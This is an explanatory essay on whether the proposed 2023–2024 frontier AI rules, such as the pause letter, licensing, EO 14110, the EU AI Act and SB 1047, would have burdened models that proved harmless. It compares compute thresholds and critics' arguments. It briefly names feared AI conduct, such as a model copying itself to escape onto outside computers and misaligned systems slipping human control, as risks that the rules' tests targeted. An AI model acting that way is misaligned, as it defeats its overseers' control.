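# The argument that early frontier AI rules would have regulated systems that proved harmless

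## What rules for advanced AI were proposed in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024, governments, campaigners and some AI companies proposed rules for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Their main concern was that such models might soon help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure, or might act outside human control. Critics have since argued that the models of that period caused no such catastrophe, and that urgent rules would have imposed burdens without any benefit. The strength of this argument depends a good deal on which rules the critics mean, since the proposals ranged from reporting requirements to a halt on training.

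### The models, and how lawmakers measured them

The leading models of 2023 were large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and follow instructions. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 followed in July. The best models could write working code and pass professional exams, but all of them sometimes made up facts.

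OpenAI and Anthropic kept their models on servers they controlled, so they could monitor use and withdraw a model. Meta published Llama 2's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model like this one, and anyone can download it, run it and modify it, including by removing its safeguards.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies.

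Lawmakers were worried about capability and used compute as a stand-in for it. In 2023 there was no agreed test for dangerous capabilities, and such a test can only be run once a model exists, whereas a developer knows its compute budget before training starts. Bigger training runs had also tended to produce more capable models, and the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called total computation "a good proxy" for a system's power. But inferring danger from compute can fail, because better algorithms can produce the same capability from less compute, and a capable model is not necessarily dangerous.

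### From the pause letter to the EU AI Act

The first prominent proposal, and the most drastic, was an open letter published on 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4's release, by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to one. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then check. The institute also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It did not ask anyone to withdraw models already on the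 market, including GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but the companies did not pause, as Aguirre conceded a year later in *The Pause Letter* (2024).

In May 2023, two months after the letter, Sam Altman, chief executive of GPT-4's developer, OpenAI, proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee. Under licensing, a developer needs official permission before it trains or releases a model. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman recommends a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass specific tests before release, for example on whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results.

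Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman where to set the threshold for requiring a license. Altman replied that a threshold based on compute would be easiest, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred one based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was not meant for what models could do at the time.

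The other witnesses disagreed about how to regulate AI. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the US Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of it. Altman later changed his position. Fortune (2025) reported that by May 2025 he was asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

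President Joe Biden took a milder course in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government demand information from industry. Companies developing the most powerful models had to tell the government about:

- training runs under way or planned, and how they protected them from intruders;
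- who held the model's weights, and how the holders secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model.

Until the government issued testing guidance, the test results had to include any testing related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over events and self-replication. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ if they were trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in about eleven and a half days. No company needed permission to train or release a model.

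Biden ordered a consultation on how to handle open-weight models. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence on these models' marginal risks was not yet enough to justify restrictions. It recommended that the government gather more evidence and keep the option of restricting some future models.

The European Commission drafted the EU's AI Act in 2021 around particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. Negotiators added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's success, and the European Parliament passed the Act in March 2024. The duties for general-purpose models come in two tiers. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.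 Regulators treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with roughly 10²³ FLOP or more, according to *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a guide by the law firm Steptoe. Open-source providers are exempt from the documentation duties unless their model falls in the upper tier.

The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission describes as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to belong in this tier once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of Biden's figure. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can move the threshold. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers in this tier must notify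 the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

### California's SB 1047

The most contested proposal was a California bill, SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 and the legislature passed at the end of August. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. The bill also applied to developers who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could reset the compute thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

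Wiener's target was what participants in this debate call catastrophic harm, roughly mass casualties or at least hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. The bill's legal term was "critical harm", and its definition had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
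- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

In each case a covered model, or a version derived from one, had to have caused or "materially enabled" the harm. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count as a critical harm, however severe it was. That exclusion added a test of uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task compared with other tools such as a search engine.

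Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under the developer's control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, an important limit for open-weight developers. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol describing how the company would test for critical harm and when it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The company then had to publish a redacted copy.

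Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. A senior officer had to sign an annual statement of compliance, and the company had to report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

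Under the bill, the Attorney General could sue over any violation and ask a court for damages or an order to stop. The large fines applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. For a model at the bill's $100 million threshold, the caps were $10 million and $30 million. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, point out that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law. They read the bill as mostly spelling out how to meet that duty, while giving the state new power to act against companies that refused to test.

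Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) first objected to using model size to decide which systems to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that a law that did not cover them could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not distinguish systems by whether they were used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions" of a large model. He wanted any framework to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

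One of these objections implies that the bill covered too few models, and another that it burdened too many harmless uses. Neither is a claim that the danger was imaginary. Newsom wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and explicitly disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Critics who cite the veto as an early judgment that frontier models were harmless attribute to Newsom a view he did not express in it.

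### Four kinds of rule

It is more useful to ask how each proposed rule would affect a model that turns out to be safe than to discuss "regulating frontier AI" as one policy, as people on both sides often do.

A transparency rule requires developers to publish or report their safety practices, tests or incidents, but lets them continue their work. Biden's reporting duty was a transparency rule, as are most of the requirements in the EU's lower tier. If a model is safe, its developer loses little beyond staff time and some confidentiality.

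A mandatory safety plan, as in SB 1047 and the EU's upper tier, goes further because the developer must also adopt precautions and follow them. The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, summed up most of its safeguards in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* as having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That summary is fair but understates the audits and the ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk. The developer would still have been the first to judge that risk. The bill's proposed Board of Frontier Models would have approved regulations and guidance but had no authority over individual models.

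With licensing, an official makes that judgement before the developer can proceed, so even safe models must wait for approval. Altman proposed licensing in May 2023, and that October the Future of Life Institute and the campaign group Encode Justice published a joint letter titled *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. A ban or pause involves no judgement about individual models. If the laboratories had accepted the March 2023 letter, they would have stopped training all models more powerful than GPT-4, losing whatever good those models might have done in the meantime.

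The objection that early rules would have imposed large burdens for no benefit is much stronger against a pause or a licensing system than against a requirement to report test results.

### What became law

The licensing agency and the pause never came about. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025. His June 2026 order invites companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this review as voluntary and short of formal licensing, but notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

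California later passed SB 53, a less demanding bill that mainly requires transparency. Newsom signed it in September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ threshold but drops SB 1047's requirements for a shutdown capability and annual outside audits. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

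The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

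## What exactly is the argument, and who makes it?

The most demanding proposals of 2023 and 2024 never took effect, so the argument that early rules would have been wasted is mostly about what would have happened if they had. Step by step, it runs like this:

1. Advocates justified urgent rules for frontier models by predicting that such models might soon cause catastrophes.
2. The models that the rules would have covered caused no catastrophe.
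3. The rules would have had real costs, for developers and for the people who use their models.
4. Therefore the rules would have imposed costs and brought no benefit.

The conclusion follows only if the rules could have done no good beyond preventing a catastrophe from those particular models. Officials might also have learned something from developers' test reports, or an early rule might already have been working when more dangerous models appeared. A critic of the rules needs a reason to think those benefits were worth nothing.

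The second premise also combines two claims, that the rules would have covered certain models and that those models did no catastrophic harm. If a rule would have covered no model of its time, the premise is trivially true, and the rule's early costs would also have been small.

### Three versions of the argument

Critics use this reasoning to reach different conclusions, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

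The outcome version is the claim that a particular rule, such as the pause or SB 1047, would have been wasted. Whether that is true depends on which models the rule would have covered, what those models did and what compliance would have cost. Because this judgement is made in hindsight, someone can accept it and still think that legislators who backed the rule were acting sensibly on what they knew then.

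The track-record version is that if people warned about one model after another and nothing terrible followed, the public should trust their next warning less. This can be true even if no rule ever cost anyone money.

How much trust the forecasters should lose depends on what they predicted. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the forecasters have the odds right and that there is no danger at all. If the forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of catastrophe by a certain date and the date passes without one, confidence in them should fall from 50 percent to about 9 percent (0.1 divided by 1.1). If they gave a 5 percent chance, it should fall only to about 49 percent (0.95 divided by 1.95). A few quiet years can't refute forecasters who gave neither a date nor a probability, but that doesn't count in their favour.

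The justification version holds that a government has no right to restrict people because of harms that nobody has demonstrated. Later outcomes, whether harmless or catastrophic, are not evidence for or against this principle, so anyone who relies on it can drop the second premise.

### GPT-2 as the precedent

The closest thing to a precedent is from 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2 because it expected people to misuse it. One of those involved later checked the predictions.

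OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had learned from 40 gigabytes of internet text and could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full one because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam, not mass casualties.

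OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It was partly meant as practice for later models. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI would have to create its own if there were none.

Many language researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity. The digital-rights group EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

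Jeremy Howard, a founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai who later became a leading critic of licensing, responded more sympathetically. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that another organisation could train an equivalent model in a month on 80 rented processors, for about $50,000, or perhaps double that with trial and error. Withholding the model would therefore provide a couple of months of "breathing room", which Howard welcomed. But it would also keep the technology from small organisations, while a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford to train its own model. Howard said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model, but he was sure that people would use it maliciously.

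OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages, from smallest to largest. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the process, explains that the gaps between stages gave the company time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. The first version had 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

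The research done in the meantime was not especially reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published in August, reported a Cornell University experiment in which 72 percent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI thought a useful detector of machine-written text would need to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time, and existing ones reached only the low to mid-90s. By then the company had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

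In November, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* said the company had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no sign of anyone doing it, and it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had meanwhile shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four ideologies.

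That finding is weaker than later retellings make it sound. OpenAI announced it on the day it released the full model, so it could not cover how people would use that model after its release. The 774-million-parameter version had been public for only about three months. OpenAI's evidence was consistent with a harmless model, but also with one that few people had yet tried to misuse, or whose misuse nobody had noticed.

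### What Clark concluded five years later

Clark, by then at Anthropic, returned to the episode in his newsletter, *Import AI 375* (June 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later". In his view, the dangers had been further away than OpenAI thought and, so far at least, less significant. He thought the most disruptive use of language models had probably been churning out low-grade content to make money, which OpenAI did not list.

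Clark traced part of the error to how OpenAI had imagined its adversaries. The staff had asked what an evil version of OpenAI would do with the model, but few organisations had that much skill and money. Misuse spread only when products such as ChatGPT made the technology easy for anyone to use. He also came to accept a criticism similar to EFF's, that apart from a study of synthetic news articles, OpenAI had not run enough experiments to show that the misuses it listed were realistic.

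Holding the model back may even have been counterproductive. Clark suspected that it had provoked other groups into building and publishing similar models, partly to prove OpenAI wrong. The restriction also could not have lasted, because training became much cheaper. Clark estimated that training GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024, a two-hundredfold drop. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, a note on Clark's essay, put the cost of training a model of that class even lower, at around $20.

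Clark's lesson was mainly about timing. He thought people who understand a technology can often foresee what others will do with it but have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He called it "a big problem" when they use such forecasts to justify policy in the present. He had become sceptical of licensing and of a worldwide halt, partly because he believed governments never give back regulatory power. He asked whether people making confident statements about GPT-4 and Claude 3, himself included, were repeating the mistake of 2019.

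But Clark still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems could do, and he wrote that if models kept improving as he expected, "it may be necessary to take significant regulatory actions".

GPT-2 therefore gives the track-record version some support. The forecasters had better access to the technology than anyone, yet they misjudged when the harm would come and how severe it would be. Those are the two things a legislator most needs to know when deciding whether a rule is urgent. Howard, who had no stake in OpenAI's decision, was just as worried about disinformation, so the mistake was not confined to people who wanted restrictions.

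The case gives much less support to the claim that early precautions are burdensome and useless. OpenAI delayed one model by nine months and got some useful research out of the delay, while other groups built their own models. There was also no state coercion to justify, because a company was deciding what to do with its own product.

### Critics who argued in advance

Most of the best-known opponents of licensing and SB 1047 made their case before anyone could know whether the models would prove harmful. Few relied on the models being harmless, and some argued that restrictions would do the most damage if AI proved very powerful.

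Howard (2023) published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* in July 2023 in response to a white paper on frontier AI regulation and the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. Many of the white paper's authors had links to OpenAI and Google. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, whether an AI model, a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore deny the public direct access to them and allow only a narrow, supervised service. He argues that this gives the few people with full access a large advantage over everyone else, which grows as models become more capable. He expects others to try to steal the models or take over the institutions that control them.

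Howard thought that licensing could make matters much worse if AI did become a catastrophic threat. This is close to the reverse of arguing against rules on the grounds that AI systems are harmless. He also wrote that nobody would truly understand the effects of advanced AI until someone had built it, so legislators should not rush. He supported rules for high-risk applications and a duty to disclose when someone connects an AI system to sensitive infrastructure.

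Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reached a similar position on more practical grounds. They had already questioned one alarm in March 2023, after someone leaked Meta's LLaMA model, the predecessor of Llama 2. *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, pointed out that slightly less capable models had been public for years and that disinformation was already very cheap to produce. This argument is based on experience, but it concerns scams and propaganda, not catastrophic harm.

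Narayanan and Kapoor's case against licensing, later in 2023, did not depend on the danger being small. AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* argued that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. Governments could look for them by monitoring data centres, but falling costs would make that harder every year. The cost of training an image classifier to a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train. They thought licensing could gain "at most" a few years, and meanwhile a handful of companies would dominate the market. Thousands of products would then depend on the same few models and share their security flaws.

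No government set up the kind of licensing system that Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor opposed in 2023, so their predictions about how it would fail remain untested, even if the AI systems proved harmless.

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, led a similar attack on SB 1047 in 2024. His *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or build motors too small to be useful. In his view, safety is a property of the application, so regulators should look at the blender or the bomb. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (June 2024) made a related distinction between releasing a model's weights and deploying a system that runs on them.

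Ng conceded that nobody knew how to stop people from adapting a model to harmful ends, but argued that the beneficial uses were far more numerous. He did not say that models were harmless. He was also writing about a draft of the bill. The final version reserved its large fines for developers that broke one of their duties under it, so a company that complied had less to fear than the motor manufacturer in his example.

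Dean Ball, a policy analyst, came closest among opponents to saying that the rules were aimed at harmless models. In *The Timing of AI Regulation* (Hyperdimensional), written during the debate over SB 1047, he called the bill "simply premature". He argued that current models were not dangerous and that the bill would set a precedent for regulating new technologies on the basis of "almost entirely speculative risks". He thought lawmakers should wait for clear evidence of catastrophic potential and then write a law that fitted it, preferably in Congress.

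Ball acknowledged that SB 1047 would not have applied to any model then available to the public. His complaint was therefore not that California would be burdening the harmless models of 2024. He was answering supporters who said that by the time dangerous models arrived it would be too late to legislate. To believe that, he argued, one had to believe three things together:

- that models would jump from causing almost no harm to being able to cause catastrophic harm;
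- that such models would be out of control, because their developers had published the weights or supervised them badly, or because a malicious group had built its own;
- that governments would do nothing about it for the 6 to 18 months in which this was happening.

He found the first of these the most believable. He thought the third very unlikely, given how fast the US government had acted during the pandemic.

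This is a good way to set out the disagreement, but it overstates what the bill's supporters had to believe. They only had to think there was enough chance that all three things were true to justify a precaution, and a fairly low chance might be enough to justify a modest one.

Unlike most people on either side, Ball also said in advance what evidence would count against him. He wrote that anyone who expected rapid progress towards human-level AI should expect the next generation of models to start showing catastrophic potential, and that he would not "necessarily be shocked" if evidence of this came soon. Without it, he saw little need to change the law.

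### Narayanan and Kapoor on what governments may do

Narayanan and Kapoor made the justification version of the argument most fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They also make a separate argument about legitimacy, that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example of such a limit was requiring a licence to develop certain AI models.

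Narayanan and Kapoor used this principle to explain the opposition to SB 1047. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In their experience, many of these scholars and advocates felt that the government was exceeding its authority, because its reasons convinced only people who already shared the bill's assumptions. This is testimony from two participants in the debate rather than a survey, but it helps explain why evidence about costs and probabilities persuaded so few people to change sides.

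Narayanan and Kapoor called a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that nobody can measure in advance. Of the dangers they discussed, they classed catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, as the most speculative. They did not dismiss the others. "The risk of bioweapons is real," they wrote, though they wanted governments to deal with it by controlling dangerous materials and equipment.

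The principle rules out fewer policies than some of its supporters think. Narayanan and Kapoor objected to licences and to bans on open-weight models, partly because they doubted that anyone can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. But they called transparency "unconditionally helpful" and supported incident reporting and whistleblower protections.

In a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan explained how the principle works in practice. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI might justify extraordinary government action. They considered an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to harms that are only anticipated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification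 it needs.

They cited as a warning the US government's campaign against encryption software, which included export controls and a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

Kapoor and Narayanan added that precaution is sometimes warranted. In their view, the burden of proof grows with the severity of the restriction, and they preferred to invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They did not propose a flat rule that the state may never act on undemonstrated harms. Such a rule would be simpler but much harder to defend, since it would forbid even a minor precaution against a likely disaster.

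In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected capabilities to continue improving quickly. They called advanced AI "transformative" and took seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor have not since argued that events proved the early warnings were unfounded, so anyone who cites them to show that frontier AI turned out to be harmless has misread them.

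### Critics who argue from what happened

Critics who argue from what happened have tended to do so briefly, and none of those discussed here sets out the full outcome version of the argument. Opponents in 2023 and 2024 described the burdens of the rules. Later writers have pointed to the absence of disaster, mostly without asking which models a given rule would have covered or what burdens it would have imposed.

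A typical example is *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (March 2025), by the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The review welcomed a retreat from the "more panicky approaches to AI regulation that held sway in 2023". The remark implies that the earlier fears were excessive, but it describes a mood and does not assess any rule.

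David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went further in August 2025, writing on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Axios reported the post in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution reproduced it with approval in *David Sacks is correct*. Sacks meant the prediction that one leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, five American companies were competing closely, overtaking one another with each release and specialising in different things.

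Sacks's argument is about the track record of a single forecast. He did not mention SB 1047 or the pause letter, and he did not claim that any rule would have been wasted. The forecast he attacked was only one of the reasons people gave for the early rules. A model could help someone make a biological weapon without racing ahead of its competitors, and five competing models with that ability would be worse than one. Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

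Less than a year later, on 4 June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, partly because self-improving AI systems might make it more likely that humans lose control. Three days later, Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project replied with the plainest statement of the track-record version of the argument. It said the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in 2023 "before runaway AI destroyed humanity", and that three years on AI was more capable and more widely used, "yet humans are still around". It added that most of those who had predicted extinction had since switched to predicting the end of human work, and that US unemployment was still only 4.3 percent.

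Humanity's survival is a poor test of the pause letter. Its signatories raised the loss of human control as a risk and set no date for it, so three years without it are only slight evidence against them. Also, nobody would be left to write about human extinction if it had happened. The comparison with unemployment is fairer because people could observe and measure it, although it again matters how soon the forecasters expected it.

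Mueller also had reasons for scepticism that did not depend on how the three years had gone. His essay *The Myth of AGI*, which Clark discussed in 2024, argued that the idea of a machine with general intelligence makes no sense, that machines do not acquire goals of their own, and that intelligence alone would not give them power over the physical world. The 2026 article also repeated an older objection that would be just as strong if the danger were real: a pause is unworkable because rival governments would neither trust one another to stop nor submit to inspection.

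The same article accepts that Claude's ability to find software vulnerabilities poses "real cybersecurity risks". This gives the early warnings some support, because the harms SB 1047 was meant to prevent included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

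## Which existing models would the proposals have covered?

Critics who say that early rules would have burdened harmless models have to show that the rules would have applied to those models. Most of the proposals set a compute threshold, so critics can largely establish this by comparing each model's training compute with the threshold.

### How much compute the models took

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. About two, a multiplication and an addition, compute the model's prediction, and the other four compute how to adjust the parameters.

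OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

For the largest version of Llama 2, Meta used 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Llama 2 70B has fewer than half as many parameters as GPT-3, but training it took nearly three times as much compute because Meta used much more text. The same calculation gives about 1.6 × 10²³ operations for the 13-billion-parameter version and 8.4 × 10²² for the smallest version, which has 7 billion parameters.

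OpenAI has not published either number for GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 25 times as much as Llama 2 70B. An outside estimate like this could easily be off by a factor of two, but the true figure would have to be almost five times higher than the estimate to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's executive order and SB 1047. Anthropic has not published Claude 2's figures either, though nothing suggests that it took more compute than GPT-4.

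Some proposals would also have covered a model if it scored high enough on MMLU, a test of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets about 25 percent right. GPT-3 scored about 44 percent and Llama 2 70B scored 68.9 percent. GPT-4 scored between 86 and 90 percent, depending on how testers prompted it.

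### The thresholds compared

In January 2024 the blogger 1a3orn disputed the common reassurance that nobody had tried to ban open-weight models already in use. 1a3orn listed organisations whose proposals would have restricted Llama 2 or capped open models at about the level they had already reached.

The inventory gives most space to three organisations that proposed compute thresholds. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, sent its proposal to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in 2023. The Future Society, a think tank, wrote its proposal for the EU's AI Act. The Center for AI Policy was a new lobbying group in Washington. The table lists their thresholds, as 1a3orn reported them, alongside those that governments and legislators chose.

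| Proposal | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Other triggers | GPT-3 (3.2 × 10²³) | Llama 2 70B (8.4 × 10²³) | GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | 10²³ | 80 billion parameters, or over 70% on MMLU | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| The Future Society, top tier, 2023 | 10²³ | Over 68% on MMLU | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Center for AI Policy, by January 2024 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Over 85% on MMLU | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
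| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10²⁵ | Designation by the Commission | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 1047, as passed | 10²⁶, at a cost of over $100 million | Large-scale fine-tuning of a covered model | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The pause letter is not in the table because it set no numerical threshold. It applied only to systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would not have stopped GPT-4, Claude 2 or Llama 2. It might have delayed Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

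The EU's threshold was the only one enacted into law that covered the top models of 2023. Soon after negotiators agreed on the systemic-risk category, Lawfare described it as including models trained with roughly as much compute as the most powerful of the day. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, likewise counts GPT-4 and similar models as already qualifying. But models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so OpenAI has not yet had to meet the category's requirements for GPT-4.

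### Checking the inventory

The Center for AI Safety's proposal, as 1a3orn quotes it, treated a system as "powerful" if it met any of the three tests in the table. Llama 2 70B was just under the limits for parameters and MMLU but was trained with more than eight times the threshold compute, so it would have counted as powerful. The organisation also wanted to update the compute threshold as algorithms improved, which in practice means lowering it, so the rule would have covered more models over time.

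The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #12* endorsed licensing and said that startups and open-source developers "would likely be unaffected", because current proposals required licences only for a handful of frontier systems, such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The same issue mentioned that a team in Abu Dhabi had built the world's best open-source language model. That model, Falcon, had 40 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, above that threshold. However, the proposal offered 10²³ only as an example, so the organisation might have accepted a higher figure.

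1a3orn's account of The Future Society's proposal is consistent with the organisation's own. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) divides the field into three tiers, using training compute as a rough measure of how general a model's capabilities are. Models in the top tier would have had to meet every requirement. The organisation counted about ten providers in that tier. Fewer companies than that had a model like GPT-4 in September 2023, which suggests that the threshold was well below GPT-4.

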